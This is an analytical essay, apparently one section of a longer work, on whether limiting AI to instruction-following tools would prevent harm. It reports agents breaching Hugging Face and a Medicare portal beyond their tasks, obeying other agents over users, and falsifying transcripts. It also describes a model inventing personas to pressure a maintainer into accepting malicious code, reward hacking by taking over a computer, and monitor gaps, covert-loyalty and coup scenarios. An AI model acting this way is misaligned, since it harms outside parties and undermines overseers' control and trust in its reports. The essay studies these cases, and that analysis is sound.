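Their account of why the agents did it is less certain. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said they did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although the ones the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests.

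The three had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and the company could remove confidential information from their published findings. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also could not run the research model that did most of the damage. All public information about the model's training therefore comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether clearer wording would have helped.

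### A government test and a health portal

That same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the cybersecurity exercise mentioned in the previous section. It tested seven models in a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

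Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode. Agents on long jobs periodically condense their earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated websites. Even with 16 such additions, it attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

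They also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the attack. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm someone real. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote more often that it might be in a safety test, which may partly explain its restraint. Herd proposed asking obedient agents how they would interpret a command as a safeguard, but these results weaken it because a model can give the right answer and then act against it.

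In the third case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June.

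### What would have prevented them

A complete ban on agents would have prevented all three incidents, since a chatbot cannot log in to a server or open a fake account. But the ban would have had to cover research as well as products. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and AISI was using Mythos 5 in a configuration that the public could not buy. If a law had required only commercial products to be tools, both incidents could still have happened.

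OpenAI had already tried to block network access, but its sandboxes still had connections to other company systems. AISI chose to allow internet access so that agents could download software for the exercise. In both tests, engineers could have loaded the necessary software in advance and used computers with no outside connection. An agent without a connection could not have reached the Medicare portal either. Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to rely only on securing test environments, because more capable agents will find more holes. That objection is strong against software barriers but weaker against physically disconnected computers. However, a commercial agent that books trips or answers email would lose most of its value without network access.

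A person who approved each command would probably have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face, but checking every command could take too long. If 10,000 agents each took 1,000 steps, and a person needed ten seconds to check each one, the checking would take almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Those figures are invented, but the real ones may well be higher. Requiring approval only for actions that affect somebody else is more practical. The open-source project already worked that way, and the malicious code went no further because the maintainer refused it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

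OpenAI has tried having another model do the checking. Its automatic reviewer, run on records of the attack, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In a separate test, giving the models the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made them more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym tasks. If harm fell in proportion, m, the fraction of misalignment harm that remains, would be below 0.01 even without restricting AI systems to instruction-following tools. That figure is too optimistic as a general estimate, because the results are preliminary and OpenAI obtained them after the attack, when it knew what to look for and had an interest in showing that its models were safer in its products than in its tests.

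**A narrower task.** The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved task. OpenAI could have left these tasks out, or let agents report that a task was impossible and stop, which it now rewards in training. AISI's evidence suggests that these measures would help but not be enough. Errors in its instructions made some runs look unsolvable, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. Limiting the models to one domain would have made little difference, because they were already working only on hacking.

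**No reinforcement learning on outcomes.** OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website did not let it set the time. The agent took control of the whole computer, changed the time and earned the reward. During one training run, such probing and serious cases of agents sharing information without permission both became more common. This is better evidence than most experiments offer, because it comes from the model that caused the harm. But OpenAI published trends and examples rather than a comparison with a model trained without those rewards. The earlier experiments on reward hacking also suggest that changing what developers reward can work too. There is no comparable information about how Mythos 5 came to behave as it did.

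Better obedience would also have helped, but only if the agents had known whom to obey. They ignored ExploitGym's instruction to use one particular flaw, but were much more willing to follow each other. One agent paused because its user had not asked it to attack Hugging Face, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Herd had warned that an instruction-following system must be able to recognise the person in charge, and these agents could not do so reliably.

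Ordinary security might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If the staff on call had stopped the run on 27 June and found out what the agents were doing, the July tests would probably not have gone ahead in the same form. OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had a similar monitor in July but was not running it on these tests. Hugging Face's users could have kept their credentials private. Prompt software updates would have helped less, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. The institute ended every run within an hour of that alert, so a monitor built to watch the exercise could have led it to stop the activity up to three days earlier.

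### Goal-seekers or plot extenders

People who accept the same account of these incidents still disagree about what caused them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio blames the way companies train their models. He points to the goals a model picks up from human text and to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing its raters. After training, he argues, the model still chooses actions likely to earn rewards, as if rewards were still coming. He says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism and do not imply consciousness. He expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless companies change how they train, because larger models with more training are better at finding actions that would earn rewards. He proposes Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, as an alternative.

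On this view, overlapping goals are enough to explain why the agents on the message board cooperated. They all believed they faced the same scorer, so each could expect to do better if they shared what they knew.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that such incidents show the limits of these systems' intelligence. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense. Archer and Suhendra say that language models cannot do this. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the earlier text has started, so an agent in a story about a difficult hacking challenge keeps hacking. Although they think the systems pose risks, they also find the idea of a rogue AI contradictory, because such an AI would have to be generally intelligent enough to overpower people yet unable to see that it was carrying out a command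 in an absurd way.

The charge of contradiction is the weaker part of Archer and Suhendra's case. Several of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the plan was unauthorised or unethical before continuing. Bostrom's argument that intelligence and aims can vary independently explains how this is possible, since a system can recognise that its user would object and still not choose its actions on that basis. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a written doubt is only part of the story. That may be true, but it makes their view hard to test, because almost anything an agent writes could count as part of the story.

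Plot extension is more useful for explaining how much context matters. A system with one fixed goal should not become 100 times less likely to attack because its instructions and software are different. The Hugging Face agents also did things that are odd for simple reward-seekers. Some agreed to experiments that would help agents with different tasks but were likely to end their own runs. One of them wrote that it already had almost no chance of success, but others gave up a real chance. Extending a story about loyal teammates would explain this, and so would OpenAI's training in teamwork.

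The replay of the AISI case fits both accounts. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants and concluded that its maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, whereas these mistakes all favoured continuing the attack. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which Bengio's theory predicts. But a model continuing a story about a simulated exercise would also keep finding signs that everything was simulated.

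Two experiments could help separate the explanations. In the first, researchers would take saved versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, teach both to use the same software, and give them the same impossible tasks and the same record of earlier work. The version with more outcome training should go beyond its instructions much more often if Bengio is right. If the story explains the behaviour, both versions should continue it at similar rates. The rise in probing during OpenAI's training supports Bengio's explanation, although the model may just have become better at probing.

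In the other, researchers would take agents that already had a flag and truthfully tell them that the scorer checked only the flag. A goal-seeker should submit the flag and stop, while a plot extender should often keep investigating the scorer. The July agents' behavior cannot show which kind they were, because they believed that their flags would not count.

The choice of restriction depends on why the agents attacked. If training on outcomes is the main cause, a no-goals limit would remove it. If models mostly continue the scenario in their context, a model trained without outcome rewards could still attack a server once its context resembled a hacking exercise, so developers would need to limit its actions. A no-actions limit would have stopped these attacks under either explanation.

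### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

Estimating M, the expected harm from misalignment, requires knowing how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Incident reports cannot provide that rate because nobody has counted all the times agents did their jobs without trouble. AISI and Anthropic have published partial counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected them to the real internet.

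| What the organisation examined | Number examined | Incidents or affected runs | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 only | 43 runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 runs | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| Anthropic's hacking tests with possible internet access, first search | 141,000 transcripts | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many tests and training records | 481 million transcripts | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

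The rates differ by a factor of more than 20 million, mostly because the organisations counted different things. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. AISI counted any action beyond the exercise, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted serious breaches. The Hugging Face case is even harder to express as a rate. Most of the 1,200 agents on the message board learned what to do from the others, so they can't be counted as 1,200 independent failures.

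All the runs in the table, and the Hugging Face attack, took place in tests or training, and the hacking tests ran without the usual safeguards. Developers had told the models to attack something, which few customers do. These conditions probably make the rates much higher than in everyday use. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but everyday use gets less scrutiny than a government exercise. OpenAI took nine days to recognise an attack by 700 of its own agents, and recognised it partly because Hugging Face had already announced it. A company with fewer security staff might not notice a single agent that entered somebody else's system without permission.

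## Harm done by people using obedient systems

The main objection to the restriction concerns harm done with systems that, unlike the agents in those incidents, do exactly what somebody asks. A system with no aims of its own will serve whatever aims its operator has, as Karnofsky conceded to Tallinn in 2011. In terms of the sum in the first section, the objection is that u, the fraction of misuse harm that remains under a restriction, is close to 1.

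How much an obedient system helps someone do harm depends on what that person lacks. If they lack only a fact, a text or a picture, a chatbot can supply it. A system that can only answer may not help much if they lack manual skill, willing accomplices or thousands of hours to spend on the work.

### Images and molecules

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing clothes, adding bikinis or changing poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

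CCDH estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in total over 11 days, including images of men and children. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that time. Using AI-assisted analysis, they classed 12,995 of these, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's estimate for images of children as 23,000, or one every 41 seconds.

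The sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way because the sample is so large. The estimate for children is less precise. It implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error could change it by about a fifth. Classification mistakes could affect both figures more than sampling error. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one person may appear in many images and some images may not show a real person.

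X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful", and that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. X tightened its restrictions on 14 January, but according to Engadget, the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people in images.

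A restriction to tools would have done little here. Grok performed one bounded step for each request and needed no aim of its own. A program that could only edit images would have met the narrow-domain limit and done the same harm. A strict no-actions limit would only have stopped Grok from posting the pictures. Users would have had to save and publish each one themselves, which might have slowed its spread but would not have stopped anyone from making it.

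An older case involved a program with a much narrower purpose. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how a company that normally looks for medicines had its software look for toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new substances that might be toxic.

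The software easily met two of the three limits, since it could take no action outside the computer and dealt only with chemistry. Turning its list of candidates into a weapon would still require someone to make and deliver the substance, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. The case is good evidence that a narrow tool can produce dangerous information, but it does not show how often such information would lead to harm.

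### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

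| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption: finish all three core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and by people with a record of accurate forecasts | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Participants who finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Participants who finished the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither of the two differences was statistically significant. AI clearly helped much less than the forecasters had expected, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters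 or more than doubling it.

Other results suggest a small benefit. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The chat transcripts and surveys help explain why the benefit was not larger. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn from video than from text.

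The trial tested AI that could only talk, which a restriction would still allow. If talk adds little and the main obstacle is manual work, preventing AI from taking actions could avert most of the harm it might do in this field, because an agent connected to automated laboratory equipment could do that work. A weak result for chatbots therefore slightly supports a limit on actions. Hong and colleagues did not test such an agent, and they caution against applying their results to models that have tools for automating laboratory work. The chatbots of late 2026 are also much stronger than those in the trial, so the result for advice may be out of date.

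### Changing people's minds

A system that can only talk can still do everything persuasion requires. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation of about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or a model, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

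| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The models seem to have won mainly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

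AI also had an advantage when the decision involved money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Barring the models from taking actions would have changed none of this, because they only produced text. Capping the length and speed of their replies would have removed their advantage over the most persuasive people, but nobody proposes that as part of the restriction, and it would make chatbots less useful for everything else. The effects did fade, with the AI's effect in the policy conversations falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer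 detectable after four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

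Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would have shifted the vote in a ballot on the question by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden persuasion might not have shifted votes at all.

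The hidden arguments had less effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But rarity can't explain the whole gap, because even among the people the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

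Users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more customers, and outsiders could detect this by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade, and even a shift of one point could decide a close election.

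In this experiment, the chatbot worked against its users because it followed the instructions of whoever ran the service, as a perfectly instruction-following system would. Making chatbots more obedient would not protect users from that kind of misuse, because the company's instructions normally take priority over the users' own.

The two studies are compatible. A model can be very persuasive once somebody is willing to argue with it, but few people start such arguments, and a chatbot has to wait until someone does. An agent could find people discussing an issue online and write to each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, and they warn that with AI, such work is no longer limited by a shortage of people to do it.

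### Advice and labour

An agent supplies labour as well as advice, so limiting agency also limits misuse, at least where the person lacks labour. Defenders of the restriction can use this to reply to the main objection.

In one well-known example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, and the agent did most of the work in between. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

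Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published few of the technical details other defenders would need to check it, and both the link to China and the estimate of how much the agent did came from the company itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that the agent had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the hackers still had to check its work. The doubts apply more to how independently the agent worked than to whether the hackers used it. Even if the agent did only half of what Anthropic reported, it saved a skilled team considerable time.

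An invented example shows how much labour can matter. Suppose a fraudster who copies replies from a chatbot needs 20 minutes of typed conversation to win each victim's trust. That allows 24 conversations in an eight-hour day. An agent that can hold 1,000 conversations at once would complete 24,000 in the same time. If harm is proportional to the number of conversations, a no-actions limit would leave 0.1 percent of the harm, and u would be 0.001. But if the fraudster wanted only one dangerous fact, a chatbot could supply it as well as an agent could, and u would be close to 1.

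The fraudster could also get around the limit with a short program, like Tallinn's master program, that passes messages between the victims and the chatbot. To prevent that, the developer would have to block automated access or watch for accounts that hold thousands of conversations a day. State-backed hackers can also build an agent around a model that anyone can download.

Grok complicates the labour argument. Faking a convincing photograph used to take skill and time, and Grok supplied that labour, producing about 190 sexualised images a minute. It did not need to be an agent because each image took only one step. Limiting agents therefore reduces the supply of labour only for jobs that take many steps, such as breaking into a network or running a long fraud. As models become able to do more in a single response, fewer jobs will require an agent.

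### Taking power without helpers

Seizing a country may require recruiting more labour than any other harmful act. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. In 1973, the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, although another official then dismissed the prosecutor.

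If AI systems could do all the jobs a leader now needs people to do, and they obeyed that one person, the leader would no longer need anybody's cooperation. Other people's reluctance would then no longer limit what the leader could do. This argument is strongest when the AI does exactly what the leader wants, so it doesn't depend on the AI misbehaving.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to have such loyalties by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. They worry that leaders will overcome this pressure. In one of their scenarios, an AI company trains systems to replace its senior engineers and has them follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. In another, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which takes priority.

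They also describe two routes that don't depend on open obedience. Someone could train AI to be secretly loyal, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for one person. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. A no-actions limit would affect the three routes very differently.

| Route to power | What a no-actions limit would remove | What would remain |
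|---|---|---|
| A loyal AI workforce | The workforce, since people would have to carry out orders again | Advice to the leader |
| Secretly loyal AI | Its ability to act on the hidden loyalty directly | Slanted advice to people who trust it |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | Automated hacking and control of weapons | Better plans, designs and propaganda than rivals have |

The first row gives the strongest reason to think that a restriction would reduce misuse. It also shows that the phrase "instruction-following tools" combines two separate ideas. Restricting AI to tools would keep people in the chain of command, where they could refuse, whereas making AI follow instructions more reliably while still letting it act would make a loyal AI workforce more dependable and a coup easier.

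But the argument matters less for near-term risk than its subject suggests. Davidson and colleagues assume that governments and armies have widely deployed AI systems that surpass the top human experts in the relevant fields, including some systems that can do physical work. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in April 2025, but no army could yet replace its soldiers with machines. The chance of such a coup in the next few years is probably small, but the harm would be so great that even a small chance could add noticeably to U. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place early because they estimate that by 2030 one company might be able to run millions of systems that each match a human expert.

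Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and AI company leaders as the people most able to attempt such a coup. These people are also the most able to exempt themselves from a restriction. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. But they argue that some would be hard for one person to remove, and that a leader may never consider seizing power unless an opportunity appears.

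A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the argument posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that a coup of this kind would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the leader would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to help control it. If so, removing human helpers would increase the harm from misalignment as well as from misuse.

### Refusing harmful orders

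Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse requests to help with coups, get around security, or plant secret loyalties. This would build into AI a check that people used to provide. The AI would also no longer be purely obedient, since it would sometimes refuse a request from the person in charge even when it had interpreted the request correctly.

In its Model Spec of October 2026, OpenAI tries to combine following human intent with limiting harm. The spec sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that faithfulness is the foundation but operates within firm boundaries. OpenAI sets those boundaries, developers who build on the models give directions within them, and users give directions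 within whatever the developers allow.

Within those boundaries, the models are supposed to defer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the policy as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it. If a user dictates an angry email, for example, the model may suggest that the user could regret it, but it should not act instead on its own judgement of what the user would want on reflection. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work.

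The policy allows a model to refuse a request but not to act against the person who made it. A model that only refuses to write malicious software stays close to the idea of a tool. If it copied itself elsewhere to stop its operator from getting that software, it would be an agent pursuing its own goal. Under the Spec, a model that disagrees with OpenAI's decisions should report the disagreement and accept correction.

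Whether a system can refuse requests without having goals depends on how the developer builds the refusal mechanism. Neither a fixed rule against certain outputs nor a separate guardrail, like the one that would withhold Scientist AI's answers, requires a preference about what happens in the world. But under OpenAI's Spec, models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A model that chooses one answer over another because fewer people will get hurt has a preference between outcomes. That preference is a good one, but it is still a goal by Bengio's definition.

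OpenAI has tried to keep refusals predictable. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it intended the section on staying in bounds in an earlier version to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. According to Mowshowitz, the most serious prohibitions are unchanged in the new version, but some other rules are easier to override. For instance, users can now override the duty to control and report side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change.

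A system can only refuse what it recognises as harmful. Anthropic said that the hackers in the espionage campaign had presented their work as defensive testing and divided it into tasks that each looked innocent. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar problem in politics, because an AI system usually knows less about its situation than a human official does, and people can feed it false reports of recent events. A program that plans an army's fuel deliveries may not be able to tell whom the army is moving against, even when a soldier in the capital can see it.

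Repeated attempts also weaken refusal, though less for long jobs than for short ones. If a chatbot refuses a harmful question 80 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who needs a single answer and asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting it. Suppose instead that a job takes 50 steps, the system refuses each step only 10 percent of the time, and the developer closes the account after any refusal. The chance of finishing is then about 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that refusal and monitoring may work best against the long, laborious kinds of misuse that people want agents for. If so, a restriction would add less protection against such misuse than the labour argument implies.

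Developers also disagree about what to refuse, so the strictest developer's rules protect people only from users who can't or won't switch to a more permissive system. During the Grok episode, people who wanted sexualised pictures of strangers could use a permissive system on a major social network without having to get around a stricter one's safeguards.

Firm boundaries give considerable power to whoever sets them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which control of AI is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet OpenAI writes the boundaries for its own models, and no user can change them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest rely on the same few models, the companies behind them can influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

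This matters most for coups, because Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt one. When an army receives an illegal order, thousands of soldiers decide separately whether to obey, and a leader cannot be sure how many will. Thousands of copies of one model will tend to respond the same way, and the people who control its training can change that response in all of them at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend security measures that senior executives cannot bypass. They also recommend that several independent groups test whether models follow their published rules.

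## Studies of people who check what the machine proposes

Restricting AI to tools leaves the last decision to a person, who reads a diagnosis, a draft or a command and accepts or rejects it. How much harm this prevents depends on how well the person checks. In the blackmail experiment, for instance, a rule against sending email would have helped only if an employee read the draft. Doctors and programmers check machine output every day, and researchers have measured how many mistakes they catch.

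### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

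| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient depended on the answers. The correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the middle column, so the table probably overstates how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

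A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes did compare readers' performance with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent with AI. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

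Part of the problem may be how people respond to advice from any source. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

Warning people about AI errors does not reliably protect them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The doctors whose version of ChatGPT contained planted errors scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors somewhat, but it did not eliminate it.

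More specific warnings seem to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 trained doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured traffic light showing how far to trust each answer. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light, so these doctors relied partly on other AI models to check ChatGPT's advice.

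These systems only gave advice, so a restriction to tools would allow them. Harm to patients from a wrong diagnosis would count under E, the harm from errors that people act on.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a machine may also get worse at the work itself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was on.

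The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so some other change during those months may explain part of the drop.

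A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
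|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. However, the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland, so the trial does not rule out a real loss. The trial also measured the Norwegian doctors' performance after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days when researchers tested them without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the software. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI, but less so under a restriction to tools, because people would keep using AI every day and would need their own skills to catch its mistakes.

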